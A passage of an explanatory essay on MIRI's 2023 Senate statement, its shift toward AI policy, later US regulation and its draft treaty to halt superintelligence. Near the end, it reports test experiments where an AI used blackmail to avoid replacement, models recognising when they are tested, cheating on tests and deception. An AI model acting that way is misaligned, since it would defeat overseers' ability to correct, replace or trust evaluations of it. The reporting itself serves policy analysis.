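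| Research on verifying what clusters do | The roadmap suggested examining security mechanisms on chips |
| Registry of advanced chips | None. A pending bill would verify the location of exported chips |
| Money to enforce export controls | The roadmap supported it |
| A few monitored clusters, with no military exemption | None |

The forum's four hosts, as the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, published a policy roadmap in May 2024 that advised Senate committees but had no legal force. The senators supported funding for the AI Safety Institute and for the bureau that enforces export controls. They encouraged committees to consider clearer liability, to work out when the government should require evaluations before release, and to look into security mechanisms on high-end chips. They also wanted committees to define AGI and estimate how likely and how dangerous it was. The roadmap did not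 propose a licensing office or a moratorium. Its largest figure was a target of at least $32 billion a year for AI innovation outside defence. Speaking for the Future of Life Institute in *FLI Statement on Senate AI Roadmap*, Tegmark (2024) welcomed the attention to AGI but wanted binding rules soon.

Some of this overlaps with Bourgon's list, but there is no evidence that he caused the overlap. The senators heard from many other guests, and some of the same requests had already appeared in the 2023 pause letter.

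#### Testing and the power to stop

President Trump revoked the 2023 order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and similar tasks returned only in voluntary form. His order of 2 June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), lets developers give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Officials choose the models by their ability to carry out cyberattacks, not by compute or signs that people might lose control. The White House finished the testing framework in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

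The institute still exists under a different name. It became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025 and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In June, a House committee advanced a bill to write it into law, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported. Its independence is in doubt because PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that the White House had asked staff to report to it informally. Whether the institute makes its own technical judgments matters because Bourgon wanted it to have the power to stop companies.

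The government did stop two models in June, by other means. Officials were alarmed by a claim that someone had bypassed the safeguards on Anthropic's newest systems, and first asked the company to hold back the release, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Anthropic refused. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered it to block all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company could not reliably sort users by nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone within hours. Anthropic maintained that the flaw was narrow and exposed only minor vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. It restored Fable 5 about two weeks later, Fortune (2026) reported. Before that, it had agreed to steps against cyber misuse, according to Nextgov/FCW's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026).

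This was the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model, and it came close to the emergency power that Bourgon had requested. However, it stopped people from using the models without stopping Anthropic from developing them. Rozenshtein objected that the government had acted without published standards, and urged Congress to write some. Bourgon's version would have improved on this by starting from reported test results, but he did not define "national security emergency" either. By then Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had also called for a government power to block dangerous models, with protection against political favouritism.

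#### Liability and state laws

Congress has several proposals before it. On 7 October 2026, a House Democrat proposed a draft to make it easier to sue AI developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. The same day, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published a framework for catastrophic risks. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) describes the role of federal testing in it.

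States have gone further. California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents since January 2026, and New York will do so from January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois will add annual independent audits in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits resemble the third-party scheme on Bourgon's list, but none of these duties is a licensing requirement. They may not last, because a bipartisan House proposal would override state AI laws for three years (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026).

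#### Chips

The Chip Security Act, which lawmakers introduced in May 2025 to stop chip smuggling to China, is the closest match to Bourgon's registry. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 would require a way to check whether exported chips had been diverted. The Commerce Department would choose the method, which might be location signals or inspections. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), which disclaims any legal expertise, points out that the text asks for "periodic" inspections rather than surprise ones, so a smuggler could move chips back before the inspectors arrive. The bill covers chips abroad, while Bourgon also wanted to know about chips in the United States and what owners were doing with their chips.

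The semiconductor industry's trade group called the tracking rules potentially infeasible. Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, said Nvidia's staff had privately told him the company could comply, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not confirm this. Negotiators are considering the bill for the annual defence act, and on 3 December Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott signalled support for a group of chip measures, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

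Since 19 November, the Commerce Department has required exporters to get licences for advanced chips in data centres that rent significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (2026). The rule closes part of a gap in Bourgon's plan, but it serves a different purpose, since it limits what Chinese companies can train without limiting American ones.

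#### Talks with China

No government has proposed to Congress anything like Bourgon's coalition. In September 2026 the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to ‘super intelligence’ dialogue amid AI tensions*. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed the subject again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Thorbecke (2026) in *The AI arms race has a new front*. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements. Even if that agreement holds, it would govern how armed forces use these systems, whereas Bourgon wanted armed forces not to use them at all until scientists agreed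 that the systems were safe.

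## How does the statement fit into MIRI's turn from research to policy?

Asking Congress for laws was new for MIRI, which had spent most of its history on technical research and had aimed its outreach mainly at people who might do that research. Its original goal was nearly the opposite of Bourgon's. Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the institute in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, assuming that greater intelligence brings greater morality. Yudkowsky decided this assumption was completely wrong once he looked into alignment, and the institute changed its purpose around 2003.

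Bourgon told this history in the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, published in January 2024. From about 2006 to 2012, staff mostly tried to build communities concerned with threats to humanity's survival. In 2013 they turned to theoretical research on how an ideal reasoner would work, and in 2017 to a programme with much more engineering. In a 2019 fundraising post, Bourgon credited donors with helping MIRI double its alignment research team in two years. But in December 2020 Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, wrote that the 2017 programme had "largely failed". He and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work, and they spent the next two years looking for a better plan.

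### The article and the new chief executive

On 29 March 2023, TIME published Yudkowsky's *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*. He had refused to sign that month's pause letter because he thought it asked for too little. He wanted an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, the closure of all large chip clusters, and a ceiling on training compute that would fall as algorithms improved. He argued that if a country outside the agreement built a cluster, the others should be willing to destroy it by airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear war.

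Some readers thought he was proposing nuclear strikes on countries that refused to sign. Two days later he explained that he meant accepting the risk of nuclear retaliation, and cited Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi reactor as a precedent. He also wrote that he did not expect governments to adopt the plan. One commenter on a forum copy of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* objected to a prominent figure urging pre-emptive strikes, and thought it reflected a naive utilitarianism that leads people to crazy-sounding measures. Harlan Stewart, who writes MIRI's newsletter, reported that the article was the most viewed page on the magazine's website for a week and came up at a White House press briefing.

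Meanwhile Bourgon was taking over the institute. MIRI tried out the new leadership in February 2023, made it official in June and announced it in October, with Soares as president and Yudkowsky as chair of the board. Soares explained that morale had been low and that he had seen few hopeful paths. Wider awareness of AI had since opened up political possibilities, which he thought Bourgon was better placed to use.

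Bourgon wrote to the Senate within two months of the announcement, before MIRI had publicly explained its new strategy. He introduced MIRI as a nonprofit that studies the technical problems of making AI safe. He told senators that alignment was nowhere near solved after more than a decade of research, but not that MIRI considered its own largest effort a failure. Senators would have wanted to know that, whether they took it as evidence that the problem is hard or only that one small institute had chosen badly.

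### Less hope in research, more in governments

One of Bourgon's two reasons for putting policy and communications ahead of research was that MIRI had less hope of anyone finding a technical solution in time. OpenAI's recent models had impressed some MIRI staff more than they expected. Most of MIRI's researchers answered a poll in autumn 2023, and their median forecast was nine years until AGI, with a mean of 14.6. In his statement, Bourgon had attributed a similar forecast to other researchers without mentioning his own.

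The other reason was that the public and policymakers had taken the risk of extinction more seriously than MIRI expected. Bourgon's example was the Senate forum, where Schumer had asked for everyone's p(doom) while senators and their staff took notes. At the start of 2023, he would not have predicted such interest. This is rather weak evidence, because asking the question committed Schumer to nothing and few senators had come to hear the answers.

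Bourgon doubted that the new strategy would work. He wrote that such policy efforts "seem very unlikely to save us", but that every other plan he knew of looked worse. His statement to senators a month earlier had given only the hopeful view, that steps available today would "sharply mitigate" the risks. He could consistently believe both if he thought the steps would help but doubted that governments would take them.

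If governments would not agree to a moratorium, Bourgon wanted them to build an "off switch", the legal and technical capacity to shut down a dangerous project or halt the whole field if they later decided to. Someone who thinks extinction is unlikely might still want that option. Bourgon also thought early groundwork could matter if a serious but survivable AI disaster changed people's minds.

### A compromise, or the same position in steps?

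Yudkowsky and Bourgon both wanted a worldwide halt with no exception for armed forces, and both called human extinction the most likely result without one. They also both wanted governments to track AI chips. Unlike Yudkowsky, Bourgon did not call for closing existing computing clusters or mention force, and the harshest measure in his statement is export control.

Their examples from home were also very different. Yudkowsky quoted an email from his partner about a child called Nina, who had just lost a tooth. He feared she would not live to grow up. Bourgon told senators that AI image generators might soon end his wife's graphic design business. After the forum, he told the Washington Examiner there was general agreement that AI already posed problems needing attention.

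MIRI's public message then became blunter. In the *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, published on 29 May 2024, communications manager Gretta Duleba gave the objective as "Shut it Down". She declined several people's advice to be more diplomatic, writing that plenty of other organisations were already giving politicians a watered-down message and that audiences can tell when someone is manipulating them. She also thought that only the full message would persuade governments to take such drastic measures, and feared that ordinary bargaining would reduce any law to an ineffective compromise. She called the off switch a "less dramatic request" to make in the meantime.

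The statement mostly passes Duleba's test. Bourgon told senators plainly that he expected extinction, and he described the end goal before the smaller steps, so the fairest reading is that the document presents MIRI's position as a series of steps. It compromises in two places. The interim rules would stop a company only in an emergency, which could be too late if Bourgon is right about the danger. He also proposed a coalition without saying what its members should do if export controls failed to stop a country outside it. Yudkowsky had argued that anyone who proposes a treaty should be honest about the force needed to uphold it.

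MIRI's mildest document came out only twelve days before Duleba's. On 17 May 2024, MIRI (2024) sent comments to the office of Mitt Romney, a Republican senator from Utah who had drafted a framework on extreme AI risks with three colleagues. The letter cites Bourgon's statement for its softest claim, that there is a "significant chance" of an existential threat. MIRI didn't ask for a halt in the letter. It praised the framework and wanted it to cover AI systems that act harmfully on their own, as well as people who misuse them. It also recommended outside audits and testing for such behavior during training and before release.

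The letter also warned that the framework's compute threshold of 10^26 operations would become outdated, because the compute needed for a given capability halves about every eight months. At that rate, a model that took 10^26 operations in May 2024 would take about 7 × 10^24 today. The comments are sensible but resemble the pragmatic style that Duleba was about to reject. MIRI seems to have used a different tone with the public than with congressional staff who already had a draft.

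### Objections to the turn

Lisa Thiergart, MIRI's research manager, dissented in a footnote to the strategy update. She agreed with a short push on policy but thought research was MIRI's greater strength in the longer run. She wanted technical work that regulators could use, such as safety standards and ways to measure compliance. She also expected more from persuading AI companies and scientists than from substantial regulation within one to three years. Nearly three years later there is still no federal licensing or testing requirement, so she was right about the timing.

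She got part of what she wanted. Stewart's newsletter announced a new team for the technical side of regulation, which began with Thiergart and her colleague Peter Barnett, the contacts on the letter to Romney's office. In the same newsletter, Stewart called Bourgon's statement the best current write-up of MIRI's policy recommendations, so the new team started from those five pages.

Responding to the update, one commenter on the forum LessWrong thought MIRI was giving up on research too soon, because perhaps only ten to twenty people had ever tried an original approach to alignment, many of them with similar assumptions. Physicists, by comparison, spent decades looking for the ether before Einstein dropped the assumption behind it, and progress then came quickly. Another commenter worried that if MIRI told everyone alignment was very hard and the field then made progress, or merely appeared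 to, people might ignore MIRI's warnings about anything else.

One reply was that MIRI should say what it believes, and that people should trust it less if it turns out to be wrong. A reply from MIRI's side added that MIRI also used other arguments, but accepted that the premise that nobody will solve alignment in time was essential. Without it, the writer would have been much less keen on government intervention. Bourgon's statement also depends on this premise, because the coalition doesn't make sense without it, though several of his other requests do.

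US tax law also limits how much MIRI can lobby, because it is a 501(c)(3) charity. Bourgon acknowledged this and said that MIRI worked closely with organisations that were freer to campaign.

### From five pages to a draft treaty

In May 2025, the governance team published its research agenda, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025). It sets out four ways the world might respond to advanced AI and lists about 400 research questions. In the first, countries build an off switch and later use it. In the others, the US government races to build advanced AI itself, companies carry on much as they do now, or rival states hold each other back by threatening sabotage. Barnett and Scher rated the risk of losing control as low only in the first. The ratings mostly restate MIRI's position because they are Barnett and Scher's own judgment, but the two conceded that a halt would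 be difficult to arrange and is "not a complete strategy".

That year Yudkowsky and Soares published the general-audience book that Duleba had planned, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its thesis is that if anyone builds superintelligence with techniques and understanding "remotely like" today's, humanity will go extinct. Bourgon wrote nearly the same sentence in 2023, but with "loss-of-control" instead of extinction.

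In November, the team proposed a way to prevent this. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty. It would ban new training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a leading Nvidia AI chip, outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

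If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, sixteen of them would take about five years to reach 10^24 operations, so a secret run above the legal limit would be impractical on a small cluster. But the same chips would reach 10^22 operations in about 18 days, so their owner could pass the lower threshold unnoticed.

The most controversial part is a ban on some AI research, which Bourgon had not requested in 2023. Scher and colleagues justified it with an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10^26 operations now would fit under the limit of 10^24 in a little over four years. They called restrictions on research "normally a bad idea" and hoped to keep them narrow.

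Bourgon, who gave feedback on the draft, described it to the Canadian House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics on 26 November 2025, almost exactly two years after he dated his Senate statement. Unlike the Senate forum, this meeting has a public transcript, the committee's *Evidence* (2025).

| | Senate statement, 2023 | Draft agreement and Canadian testimony, 2025 |
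|---|---|---|
| Who leads | The United States; China's place is unclear | The United States and China |
| Limit on training | No figure | Ban above 10^24 operations |
| Chips | A registry, and a few monitored clusters for frontier AI | Monitored sites for all but very small clusters |
| Research | More money for evaluations | Bans on work that leads towards superintelligence |
| Against countries that refuse | Export controls | Export controls, sanctions, then unspecified means of disruption |
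| When to resume | Broad scientific consensus, and systems secure from theft | Possible tests include years of success in alignment research and consensus on its methods |
| Evidence of misbehaviour by AI | None | Cheating on tests, signs of deception, harm to users' mental health |

The core argument stayed the same, but Bourgon now included the step he had left out in 2023, that self-preservation helps an AI system with almost any task. He explained this when asked about experiments in which a system used blackmail to avoid being replaced. He said that this had been theory ten years earlier and that researchers were now starting to see it. He admitted that the examples came from tests and looked "kind of silly".

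Some of the new evidence undermines his earlier request for mandatory testing. He told the committee that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, which threatens the validity of all future safety evaluations. A regulator that can't trust the tests has to rely more on counting chips, and MIRI's proposals had moved in that direction. He now called liability useful as an interim step but not a solution to the race. His requests of Canada were modest. He wanted its leaders to speak publicly about the danger and suggested that the House summon the heads of AI companies to testify under oath.

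The other witness, the lawyer Antoine Guilmain, doubted that a country should put a moratorium on a technology that nobody can define. This is a fair objection to Bourgon's 2023 wording, because the coalition would have banned "smarter-than-human AI" without saying how to recognise it. The 2025 draft partly avoids the problem by limiting operations and chips, which inspectors can count. But the research ban has the same problem, since someone must decide which papers lead towards superintelligence.

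By May 2026 Bourgon was describing a more gradual route. He told Clearer Thinking that governments would not jump straight to MIRI's agreement. The United States and China could begin by agreeing not to let companies openly release models with dangerous abilities, such as expert hacking. Each side could check this easily by looking at what the other's companies publish. The two countries could then add notice of large training runs and better records of chips. He admitted that the political will was missing, and that MIRI's governance team had only six people and needed experienced diplomats to take over the work.

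He also thought an agreement to halt might hold for 10 or 20 years but not for 50, because algorithms would keep improving. In 2023 he had told the Senate that solving alignment might take several generations. If both estimates are right, the halt would end before the research did. Yudkowsky and Soares's answer is to use the halt to make people more intelligent, for example by copying human minds into computers, and leave alignment to those smarter successors. Bourgon mentioned this idea in a footnote to the strategy update but not to senators.
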